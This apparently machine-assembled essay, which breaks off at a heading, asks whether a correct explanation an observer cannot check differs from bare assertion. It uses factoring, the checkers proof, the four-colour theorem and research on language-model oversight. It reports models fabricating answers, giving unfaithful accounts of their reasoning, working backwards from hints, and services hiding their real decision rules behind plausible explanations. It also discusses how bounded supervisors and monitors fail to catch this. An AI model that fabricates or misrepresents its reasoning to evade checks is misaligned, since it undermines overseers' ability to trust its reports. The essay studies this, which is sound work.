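# Whether a correct explanation that an observer cannot check differs from mere assertion

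## What it means to read, to check and to trust an explanation

An explanation is an account of why a claim is true or how something came about. People can usually test the explanations they receive, at least in part. A student can redo a derivation, for example, and a referee can rerun an analysis. But a correct explanation that is easy to follow may still take more time, skill or computing power to test than the reader has. Mathematicians faced this problem with computer proofs. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, face it when they describe a network with billions of parameters to someone who has only an afternoon to check the description.

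The philosophical question is whether a correct explanation that an observer cannot check gives the observer anything that a bare assertion would not. An observer is whoever receives the explanation and must decide whether to accept it, and can be a person, an institution or a program. A bare assertion is a claim that comes with nothing the observer can use to test it.

### Three messages

Take an observer with paper, a pencil and ten minutes. Three messages reach her from a sender she knows nothing about:

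- "8051 is composite" (that is, it has factors other than 1 and itself).
- "8051 is composite because 83 × 97 = 8051."
- "Checkers is a draw, because an exhaustive search of every line says so."

The bare claim about 8051 comes with no help, but she doesn't need any. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, here about 90, so she can divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until one goes in. The number comes from a high-school contest around 1960 that gave entrants five minutes to factor it. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls that he was sure he could get through the trial divisions in time, spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick instead, and missed the problem. (The trick is that 8051 is 90² − 7², which is 83 × 97.)

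Given the factors, the observer does one multiplication instead of up to 23 divisions. For a number this small, the explanation only saves labour. For larger numbers, the saving can decide whether she gets an answer at all. In the 1870s the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to 8,616,460,799. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know, according to the lecture slides *An Early Idea on Factoring*. The factors are 89,681 and 96,079. By trial division she would try more than 8,000 primes before reaching the smaller one, whereas multiplying the two takes a few minutes. If she knows the difference-of-squares trick, she can find the factors herself on the 56th try, so how much labour the explanation saves depends a good deal on what she already knows.

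In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) announced that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the team had been computing, on and off, since 1989. Their programs worked backwards from finished games to compute the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces on the board, about 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the opening until each line of play that mattered reached a position in that database, which took about 10¹⁴ steps.

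This proof is too long to check by hand. The team stored only the top of it, about ten million positions, and a program needs roughly two minutes to recompute what lies below each one. Recomputing all of it would take one machine about 38 years, and whoever ran it would still have to trust the endgame database.

The message as worded is also slightly false, because the search did not cover every line. The proof needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, since the others were either duplicates or provably could not affect the result. The observer with the pencil could not have caught this error. Changing the wording to "every line that could affect the result" would make the message true, but she would be no more able to check it.

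Reading an explanation means following what it says, and she can read the checkers message in a few seconds. Checking it means carrying out a test that would probably come out differently if the explanation were false, so rereading it does not count, and neither does asking the sender for a simpler version. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the same distinction for arguments written by large language models. Reading such an argument does not tell users whether to accept its claim, and questions that only ask for clarification do not count as evidence, though they may point to a useful check later.

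To trust an explanation is to accept it on grounds other than having checked it oneself. Schaeffer and colleagues offer several such grounds. They verified their results as they went, ran consistency checks, and had parts of the computation confirmed independently. They also expected sceptics, and had in mind the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which, like theirs, was too long for anyone to survey.

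### Justifications and process accounts

The messages about 8051 and checkers are both meant to show why a claim is true. Explanations of this kind are justifications, and a proof is the standard example. Interpretability researchers look for a different kind of explanation, a process account, which describes how a system came to produce its output.

Even in primary-school arithmetic, an explanation can correctly justify an answer but misdescribe how it was produced. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. The researchers found parallel paths inside the network. One computes the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn, with the carried 1. That method does justify the answer,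 since 6 and 9 make 15, which leaves a 5 and carries a 1, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. But if the researchers are right about the paths, it is not how Claude reached 95.

They may not be entirely right, since Anthropic concedes that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. But there is separate evidence that language models do not add by carrying a 1, as people do on paper. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models, found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and proposed that they add by manipulating those helices.

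The observer with the pencil can check the carried-1 explanation in seconds and confirm that 36 + 59 = 95, but she learns nothing more about how Claude got the answer. In general, checking a justification confirms the claim without showing how the system produced it. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency", and it is enough for many purposes. They take their criterion for a useful explanation from Fok and Weld, who argued in 2024 that AI advice improves people's decisions only where it makes the recommendation easier to verify.

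An accurate account of how a model reached an answer may give no reason to believe that answer. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint at the answer, and traced the model working backwards from the hint to intermediate steps that would lead to it. Accurately reporting that process would give readers a reason to doubt the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning). They think it is dangerous to conflate the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. The thesis *Benchmarking Faithfulness*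 (2023) adds that a correct argument for the right answer, such as Claude's account of carrying the 1, is not necessarily a faithful explanation, because whether the argument holds does not depend on what the model did.

When people judge whether an explanation looks right, they measure its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. One real test of faithfulness is erasure, which deletes the input words that an explanation identifies as decisive and checks whether the model's decision changes. This is a check in the sense above, because a false explanation risks failing it. It is much weaker than multiplying 83 by 97, partly because it assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. They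 expect no explanation to be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they would rather ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next.

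### What an explanation costs, and who pays

An observer's verification budget is the total effort she can put into checking. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) formalizes this idea with a supervisor who receives a question and a model's response. If verifying the response takes no more effort than the budget B allows, the supervisor also receives the result of the verification. Otherwise, the supervisor sees only the question and the response, cannot distinguish a well-grounded answer from an invented one that reads the same, and must give both the same reward.

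That definition is all or nothing, which suits the checkers message but not most reviewing, where people check only part of what they are given. Bańka and Chudziak's *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) instead measures the budget by B, the number of kinds of claim that a validator picks at random from a fixed list and tests. If an audit begins and B is zero, the outcome is inconclusive and the cautious rule is to reject. The unit matters less than keeping the budget tied to a particular observer, because someone who knows Fermat's trick can check more in ten minutes than someone who doesn't.

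The matching quantity is explanation cost, the least total effort needed to produce an explanation, put it into a form that a given observer can check, and check it. The observer must be able to "faithfully check (not merely read)" the explanation, a phrase from a submission that the forum LessWrong rejected. Explanation cost has four parts, which vary greatly between the examples.

| Explanation | Producing | Stating | Reading | Checking |
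|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 × 97 = 8051 | up to 23 trial divisions | one line | seconds | one short multiplication |
| 89,681 × 96,079 = 8,616,460,799 | over 8,000 trial divisions, or 56 tries with the right trick | one line | seconds | a few minutes of long multiplication |
| The checkers proof | computing on and off from 1989 to 2007 | many tens of terabytes in full | seconds for a summary | about 38 machine-years for the forward search |

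The sender produces and states an explanation, the observer reads and checks it, and work can be shifted from one to the other. The checkers team lacked the storage to write down the whole proof, with every line followed to the endgame database, so they kept only the top of it and left the rest to be recomputed. This reduced what they had to store but left more work for anyone checking the proof. An explanation is within an observer's reach if she has the resources to read and check it, regardless of how much work the sender did.

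*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that generate candidate discoveries and then verify them, also separates the effort of generating from that of verifying. In one simple model, verifying a candidate of length ℓ takes effort τ₀ℓ^β, with β at least 1. A proof ten times as long therefore takes ten times the effort to check if β is 1, and a hundred times if β is 2. Once verifying takes much more effort than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on the speed of checking, and making generation easier barely helps. Process accounts can take a lot of effort both to produce and to check. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits its method found, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

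### How much a passed check is worth

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose that 95% of true claims pass a certain check and 10% of false ones do. (The other 5% of true claims might fail because the observer makes a mistake in her working.) A pass has a likelihood ratio of 95/10, or 9.5. If she began at even odds, she is now at 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%. If she began by giving the claim a 1% chance, the same pass raises it to about 9%. A failed check has a ratio of 5/90, which lowers even odds to a probability of about 5%. Multiplying 83 by 97 to check a pair of factors is a much stronger test, since a wrong pair passes only if she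 makes a mistake.

If the sender would have written an equally good explanation had the claim been false, the observer was as likely to receive one either way. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the observer's odds stay the same. Clarity, detail and enjoyable prose don't change this ratio if the sender can produce them equally well for falsehoods.

The ratio can fall below 1. Mason and Anand asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. In a random pair of one correct answer and one fabrication, the model had stated more confidence in the correct one only about three times in ten, so high stated confidence was evidence against an answer on those questions. Some questions encouraged fabrication, for instance by asking about a syndrome with a made-up name, so the effect may well be weaker in ordinary use.

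A false explanation can be excellent evidence that a model's answer is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words that mattered to a model's decision, but actually highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would judge the decisions well, because they would trust the ones with sensible-looking highlights, and those would be correct. But the highlights would be worthless as an account of the model's reasoning. An observer therefore has to keep track of whether a piece of evidence supports the model's answer or the explanation of how the model reached it.

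Most real checks are partial, and their value depends on how much goes unchecked. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work this out for a document of n claims, of which a reviewer checks b at random. A sound document always passes. A bad one with f false claims passes if the reviewer happens to miss all of them, which has probability

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways of choosing b claims out of n. Say there are two false claims and the reviewer checks five. In a document of 10 claims the bad version slips through 22% of the time, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. In a document of 80 claims it slips through 88% of the time and the ratio drops to about 1.1, which is close to no evidence at all. A reviewer who starts at even odds and wants to end at 80% has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

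Bańka and Chudziak also ran the audit on documents assembled from fact-checking datasets, and the results followed the formula closely. This is a weak test, because they used the datasets' own labels as a reviewer who never errs, so the results were bound to be close to the formula. The dilution it describes does occur when a long text contains a few errors and the reviewer samples blindly, and a long proof with one bad step is the hard case. The problem mostly goes away when errors grow in proportion to length. With a fifth of the claims false, a reviewer who passes an 80-claim document can still be about 76% confident in it.

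### Two questions in one

When we ask whether a correct explanation that an observer cannot check differs from an assertion, we are asking both whether the two differ in fact and whether the observer can tell them apart.

For checkers, the explanation clearly differs in factual content from the bare assertion. "Checkers is a draw" could be a guess, and for decades it was something grandmasters only suspected. The explanation adds that a particular computation took place and covered the lines that matter. Those claims could be false even if the game is a draw, as the claim about "every line" was, and people with enough computers could check them.

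What the observer with the pencil can tell depends on a narrower quantity than the likelihood ratio of the whole message. The sender's bare word already carries some weight, and the explanation has to add to it:

odds after = odds before × ratio for the assertion × ratio for the explanation, given the assertion

Suppose an observer starts at even odds on a claim, and the sender is three times as likely to assert a claim of this kind when it is true as when it is false. The assertion alone raises her confidence to 75%. If the sender can always supply an explanation this good, whether or not the claim is true, the explanation adds no evidence and she stays at 75%. If the sender can always supply one for true claims but for only one in four false claims, the explanation multiplies her odds by 4, to 12 to 1, or about 92%, even though she has checked nothing. She cannot tell from the text of the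 message which kind of sender she is dealing with.

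## The case that an uncheckable explanation is only an assertion

The message about checkers could have come from a team that ran the search or from somebody who made it up. The observer with the pencil receives the same words either way, and any test that would tell her which happened takes years of computer time. She may accept the message, ignore it or toss a coin, but she will do the same in both cases because she has the same information.

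If every test that would expose a false explanation takes more resources than an observer has, she sees the same thing whether the explanation is true or false. On this view, the explanation is therefore only an assertion. She asked for a reason to believe one claim and received several more that she cannot test. Accepting them all is, if anything, riskier than accepting the original claim alone. "Checkers is a draw, and a search of every line showed it" cannot be more probable than "checkers is a draw", and it is false because the search did not cover every line.

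The argument requires that true and false explanations look the same to the observer, and also that convincing false ones are about as easy to obtain as true ones. If nobody ever made up such explanations, receiving one would be excellent evidence, even for an observer who could test nothing.

### A supervisor who cannot afford the check

Mason and Anand prove a version of this argument that applies to training language models. Their example is the question "What did Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if there is no such researcher.

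They first consider a model that has only the question to go on. The model counts as honest if it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε in a world where there is one, and declines with probability at least 1 − ε in a world where there isn't. The question is the same in both worlds, so the model's probabilities of answering and declining are too. To be honest in both, those probabilities would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is impossible when ε is below 0.5 because the total would exceed 1. With ε at 0.1, for example, the model would have to answer at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time. It fails because it can't tell which world it is in, and a model that can look up documents may be able to.

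The supervisor is a separate obstacle. When verifying a response r to a question q would cost more than her budget B, she sees only (q, r, ∅), where ∅ stands for the missing result. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The model gives a plausible answer about the study, and verifying it would cost more than B in either world.
2. The supervisor therefore observes (q, r, ∅) in both worlds.
3. She bases her reward on what she observes, so she gives the same reward in both.
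4. Training adjusts the model according to the observation and the reward, so the expected adjustment is the same in both.
5. Honesty requires the model to answer in one world and decline in the other, and training never gives it a reason to separate them.

The supervisor cannot sort the true answers from the invented ones. She can reward the model for declining whenever she cannot check, which stops the fabrications but also loses the correct answers, or she can reward plausible answers and get both correct and fabricated ones. Mason and Anand think real supervisors usually prefer a plausible answer to none, so training tends to encourage fabrication.

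Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on, because a later supervisor cannot recover a distinction that an earlier one never saw. Mason and Anand make an exception for cases where a second supervisor goes back to the original answer or receives extra material, such as the documents the model retrieved.

### How much the definitions already contain

Mason and Anand also wrote their theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The Lean proof about the supervisor has two steps. One applies the assumption that the training adjustment depends only on what the supervisor observes, and the other applies the assumption that her observations in the two worlds are identical. It follows that the adjustments are equal. In a companion model, written in another formal language, they define the judge as someone who rejects only obvious lies,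 so a plausible lie gets past by definition.

They acknowledge this, describing the theorems as conditional and saying that the substantive question is whether the definitions fit real systems. Most of the conclusion is indeed in the definitions. That isn't a reason to dismiss it, since a conclusion that follows in two steps is hard to dispute, but it does mean that any disagreement has to be about the assumptions.

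One assumption in Mason and Anand's formula for what the supervisor sees is that a check is all or nothing. A real supervisor who lacked the resources to verify the whole answer about Dr Yamamoto might still look up whether the university employs such a person, or test a few claims at random. Mason and Anand do mention sampling, when they argue that the work of checking a text grows faster than the number of claims in it because the claims depend on one another.

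They also assume that she sees only text, with no probabilities or record of how the model arrived at its answer. Their argument about stacked judges rules out follow-up questions too.

The weakest step is the one Lean did not check, which goes from equal adjustments to the claim that no training can produce an honest model. A model that reads documents can behave differently on different documents with the same parameters. Suppose the supervisor trains it on questions she can check, and it learns to answer when the documents support an answer and to decline when they don't. That habit might carry over to the questions she can't check. The proof doesn't rule this out, though nothing guarantees it. The proof supports the narrower conclusion that rewards for unchecked answers cannot favour the honest ones.

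Mason and Anand narrow the theorem's scope by saying that the bounded supervisor stands for someone overseeing a model already in use, because people who prepare training data can spend as long as they like on each example. This is an awkward restriction for a theorem about learning, but it suits the observer with the pencil rather well. The useful part of the proof for her is the step from identical observations to identical treatment, which holds whether she is handing out rewards or deciding what to believe.

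### Showing the supervisor more than text

As a remedy, Mason and Anand propose exporting some of the model's internal numbers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability p for every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, is zero when a single token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The model already computes the probabilities, so exporting the entropy adds only about 2.4% overhead.

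The test used 200 questions. Half had answers, and half asked about things like invented people, fictional diseases and future events. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters responded to all of them. Entropy reached a pooled AUC of 0.757, meaning that, given one question of each kind, it ranked the pair correctly about 76% of the time. The models' own statements of confidence had scored between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is guessing.

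The gap is smaller than it looks, because a signal that ranks pairs wrongly 72% of the time ranks them correctly 72% of the time when reversed. A supervisor who knew about the inversion could therefore have scored between 0.64 and 0.72 using only the confidence stated in the text. The comparison with entropy is rough, because the confidence figures compare correct answers with fabrications, while the entropy figure compares answerable questions with unanswerable ones. Response length scored 0.63, since fabrications tended to be longer. So the text did contain evidence about which answers were invented, at least in models that nobody had trained to hide it.

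Mason and Anand then let a supervisor check a fixed share of the answers and compared ways of choosing which ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct after these checks. The row for random selection was calculated for this report as a comparison, and assumes that checking a wrong answer always corrects it.

| How the supervisor chooses what to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
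|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| At random (calculated) | 78.2 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| By length | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| By entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| By entropy, with lookups for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

Entropy beats length by 2.5 to 3.9 points, a useful gain for very little money. But "budget" means different things in the theorem and the experiment. In the theorem, B limits the resources the supervisor can use to check any one answer, and some answers require more than that. In the experiment, she can check any answer she picks, and the budget limits how many. The experiment is therefore about how to allocate a limited number of checks, and it has no bearing on answers that nobody involved has the resources to check.

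Entropy also fails on citations. The models produced invented references with low entropy and real ones with higher entropy, so the signal flagged the real ones. The fix was to look the references up, which is an ordinary check against the outside world. Mason and Anand describe fabrications as low in entropy in some places and high in others, and citations are an exception only if fabrications normally have high entropy. The signal also misses other kinds of confident errors. It may weaken as models improve, because a well-trained model's "I don't know" has low entropy, just like a correct answer.

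To an observer who cannot run the model herself, the entropy figures are just another claim from the provider, who could have made them up. Mason and Anand mention devices, such as tamper-evident logs, that would make the figures harder to fake, but they point out that the system's owner decides whether to offer them.

### The bouncer problem

A service can easily give a convincing false explanation to an observer who cannot see how it works. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their white shoes.

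In Le Merrer and Trédan's model, a customer submits her details to a remote service, which returns a yes or a no with an explanation. Some of the details are legitimate grounds for a decision, and others, such as sex or nationality, are grounds that the provider wants to conceal. The model constrains a dishonest provider as tightly as possible. The provider must explain every decision, and the explanation must fit the customer's own details and lead to the decision she received. She can check all of this, but not whether the stated rule holds for anybody else.

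These restrictions don't protect her. A provider can decide on the concealed grounds, find a different rule that uses only legitimate details and gives the same decision in her case, and then accurately describe that rule instead of the one it used. Such a rule always exists. With yes-or-no decisions, exactly half of all possible rules over the legitimate details give the decision she received, because every rule that does has an opposite that doesn't.

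An honest provider that actually used the rule could have sent her the same words, so she cannot tell from one decision and its explanation which kind of provider she is dealing with. Studying the explanation more closely would not help, because the evidence she needs is in how the service treats other people.

Comparing several explanations can expose the lie. If the bouncer turns one man away for wearing white shoes and then admits another man in white shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they agree in every legitimate detail but get opposite decisions. A service has at least one such pair if it uses the concealed details, and none if it ignores them. But the customer can be sure of finding a pair only by trying every possible input.

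To see how hard the search is in practice, they trained 30 small neural networks to label people as good or bad credit risks, using a German dataset with 24 details about each of 1,000 bank customers. They then took 50 profiles and replaced sensitive details in each with those of the other 49 people. Changing the entry for sex and status altered the network's verdict in 0.27% of cases. The figure was 1.40% for age, 1.86% for employment, 2.27% for being a foreigner and 4.25% for all four at once. Random values for a single sensitive detail altered the verdict more often, in 8.09% of cases, but they produce odd profiles that a service might spot.

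If a fraction p of swaps exposes a contradiction, then n independent swaps all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of catching the service, a customer needs about 107 pairs if she changes all four details together, and about 1,704 if she changes only sex and status. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9% rather than the 99% they state.) If she tests 20 pairs, changing all four details, an honest service always passes and one of these networks passes 42% of the time. Finding no contradiction therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favor of honesty. If she changes only sex and status, the ratio is about 1.06, which is almost no evidence.

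Few people can submit 20 loan applications to the same bank, and a provider can limit or block anyone who tries. But these were ordinary credit models, and a service that discriminated more heavily would be easier to catch. Customers could also pool their results, so that each had to submit fewer applications. In the bouncer problem, then, a large enough group can check an explanation that one person cannot.

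### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Economists have long separated messages that anyone could send from messages that only a truthful sender could. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied the first kind, now known as cheap talk. In their model, an informed sender passes a message to a receiver, who cannot verify it and then acts. Sending the message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff.

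Suppose the ideal dose of a drug lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An expert knows the dose and a doctor doesn't. The doctor wants to give exactly the ideal dose, but the expert wants the doctor to give 0.1 more. If the doctor believed precise figures, the expert would add 0.1 to each, so the doctor can't rely on them. The most the expert can credibly say is whether the ideal dose is below or above 0.3, and the doctor then gives 0.15 or 0.65. When the ideal dose is exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so the expert has no reason to misreport. If the expert wanted the doctor to give at least 0.25 more than the ideal dose, nothing the expert said could tell the doctor anything about it.

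A larger vocabulary makes no difference. The expert could send a number to ten decimal places or a long essay on pharmacology, and the doctor would still learn only which side of 0.3 the dose is on. This supports the view that an uncheckable explanation is only a longer assertion. It also rules out the stronger view that such an explanation is worth nothing, because cheap talk can inform the doctor to the extent that the expert wants what the doctor wants. The doctor can rely on it because of those shared interests, and the pharmacology adds nothing.

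The outcome changes if the sender can stay silent but cannot lie without being caught. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) analyses a seller who knows the quality of a product and can make only true statements about it, however vague. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5 and buyers treat a silent seller's product as average, a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 will then disclose. The silent sellers now average 2, so those with a 3 disclose as well, and after them those with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so buyers can infer from silence that the product is of the lowest quality.

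Failing to supply a checkable explanation is grounds for suspicion only if an honest sender could easily have supplied one. Someone who knows a number's two large factors can always show them, so refusing to do so looks bad. No one knows how to prove the checkers result in ten minutes with pencil and paper, so the lack of such a proof is no evidence against it.

### The reply from the ontic view

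An explanation's correctness does not depend on whether the sender has an incentive to mislead or whether the observer could catch the deception. On what philosophers of science call the ontic view, an explanation is correct because of facts about the system it describes, regardless of who can check them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes this view in its definition of the research field.

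Mechanistic interpretability, as they define it, seeks explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions. The explanations must be:

- model-level, meaning that they concern the network itself and not the product built around it, with its prompts and tools;
- ontic, meaning that they refer to real things;
- causal-mechanistic, meaning that they go step by step from cause to effect without gaps;
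- falsifiable.

"The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" goes step by step but is not ontic, because there is no aether. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.

They also define what makes such an explanation faithful. A network passes numbers, called activations, from each layer to the next. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer closely match the ones the network produces, over some set of inputs. They distinguish this from merely giving the same outputs. The rule of carrying the 1 gives the same sum as Claude for 36 + 59, but if Anthropic's researchers are right about the paths inside the network, it doesn't match the steps Claude takes.

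This definition doesn't include an observer. Once someone has fixed the inputs and how close the match must be, the activations either match or they don't, whether or not anyone has the equipment to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. But once people have agreed on a standard, the time they have to check an explanation doesn't affect whether it meets that standard.

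An explanation is falsifiable only if some test could show it to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list falsifiability as a requirement without explaining it, and do not say who must be able to run the test. The most sensible reading is that somebody could, given enough resources. Otherwise the same account of a network would count as mechanistic interpretability in a laboratory that could test it, but not in the hands of a reader who could not. On this reading, an explanation can be falsifiable even if testing it takes far more resources than a particular observer has.

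Ayonrinde and Jaburi do hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter, both on the concepts she already has and on what she wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee of safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. This is compatible with the ontic view. Every network already has one correct explanation, a full trace of its arithmetic on a given input, but they regard it as a poor one because it is neither short nor illuminating. One correct explanation can be much better than another for a particular reader, and it would be natural to count how much checking she can do among the things that make it better.

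The ontic view does not help a researcher find out whether her explanation is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that researchers cannot know this in advance. They argue that an explanation that keeps predicting the activations at every layer is probably close to the truth, since its success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. That may well be right, but only people who can test the predictions can use this argument.

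They want people to believe a model because of the content of its explanations, rather than for outside reasons such as its track record. If an AI recommends a stock, they say, the user should want to hear about the company's finances, especially if the AI may be scheming. But a scheming AI can also invent a story about the company's finances. The content is a great help to a user who can check it against the accounts, but a user who cannot is in the same position as in the example of the doctor and the essay on pharmacology.

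Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the zero-knowledge proof as an example of the reverse case. This cryptographic procedure convinces an observer that a statement is true without revealing why, so she can check the statement but gets no explanation. A correct explanation that she cannot check is worth having for quite a different reason.

The ontic view therefore implies that a correct but uncheckable explanation differs in fact from an assertion, but it doesn't settle whether the observer can tell. The sceptical view is right that she can't when both its conditions hold, meaning that she lacks the resources for any test that would expose a false explanation and that senders produce false explanations as readily as true ones. She may still learn the difference from someone else. If someone with 38 machine-years to spare recomputes the checkers search, a sound proof will survive and an invented one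 almost certainly won't. She may hear the result, but she will then be relying on whoever ran the computation.

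## The case that a reliable source can replace the missing check

Almost everyone who believes that checkers is a draw believes it because other people said so. The same goes for the age of the Earth, the safety of vaccines and most of the theorems a working mathematician uses. If people had to check a claim themselves to be justified in believing it, hardly anyone would be justified in believing these things. Philosophers who study testimony, or learning from what others say, mostly think that requirement is too strict. In their view, the observer with the pencil may accept a claim she cannot test if she has good grounds for trusting its source.

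### Good reasons at second hand

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that if someone has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, she has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if she does not know the expert's reasons and could not follow them. One of his examples is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. No single author had the time and skills to do all the work, so even they took most of it on trust from one another. Hardwig concluded that deferring is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself, since people who insist on working everything out alone end up with cruder and less well-tested beliefs.

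The chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence. A hundred people who repeat that checkers is a draw add no evidence beyond the report of the team that ran the search.

On this view, the observer has a reason to accept the claim, but the sceptic is largely right about the explanation. If the expert would have explained a false claim just as readily, the observer's confidence should still depend only on the expert's reliability.

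A published explanation can still help an observer who cannot check it, because she may learn that competent people have looked for mistakes in it for years and found none.

Hardwig's experts are people, but computers can also be sources. Tyler Burge's *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) starts from the principle that a person is entitled to accept something that she understands and that a source presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge applies this to computers as well as to people, so a mathematician can know a theorem from a computer's output without first studying the machine. The entitlement gives way when she has a specific reason for doubt, such as knowing that a language model invents studies when it has none to cite.

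Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, ask for positive evidence. They accept that no effort will make some computer simulations transparent, because these have far too many steps for a person to follow. They argue that researchers may still believe the results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the program against its equations and against the world, agreement between different models, the history of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement. A researcher can collect all of this evidence without following the computation she wants to rely on. But most of it concerns other computations, so it helps her only if the new one is similar.

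### The four-colour theorem

Mathematics is a hard test for this view, because mathematicians expect a proof to let readers see for themselves that a theorem is true. The dispute began in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring countries share a colour.

Their proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers one with the fewest countries. It then does two things:

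- It gives a list of well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries and shows that any such smallest map must contain at least one of them.
- It shows that a smallest map cannot contain any of them. For each arrangement, one could shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original.

These conclusions contradict each other, so no map needs five colours. Appel and Haken did much of the work on the list by hand, but they used a computer to check the individual arrangements, which took more than a thousand hours.

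In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) objected that Appel and Haken's argument was not a proof in the traditional sense. He thought a proof must convince rational people of its conclusion, be surveyable (mathematicians can go through it and verify it), and be expressible as a formal derivation that relies only on logic. The argument convinced most mathematicians, but none of them could survey the part the computer did. Tymoczko considered it a traditional proof with a gap filled by a well-designed experiment, and he concluded that calling the result a theorem changed the meaning of "theorem".

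Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who has proved so many fine theorems that his colleagues start to accept results whose proofs he says are too long to write out. "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought "by computer" has the same form, since both are appeals to authority. The difference is that people have good evidence from experience, as in physics, that computers are reliable.

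Paul Teller (1980), in *Computer Proof*, replied that mathematicians need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that surveyability has no bearing on whether it is a proof. Surveyability also comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Nobody rejects a proof because students can't follow it, so professors' failure to follow one isn't a reason to reject it either. Other defenders pointed out that splitting a problem into cases is a standard method, and that Appel and Haken just had a great many cases. Burge replied that knowledge gained by relying on a computer need not be empirical.

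Teller seems right about what a proof is, and Tymoczko about how people came to believe this one. Most mathematicians who accepted the theorem in 1979 did so because they trusted two colleagues and a computer. They may have been entitled to, but the printed argument could not have been their reason for accepting the part that nobody could read.

The traditional part of the proof, which people had checked by hand, turned out to be no safer than the part done by computer. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student who had worked through about 40% of the argument for the list, reported a significant error in it, which Appel and Haken later repaired. In the 1990s Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas tried to verify the original proof, gave up and wrote a simpler one with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier settled most of the remaining doubts by writing out the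 entire proof, including the computations, in a form that a proof assistant could check.

### How a proof assistant moves the trust

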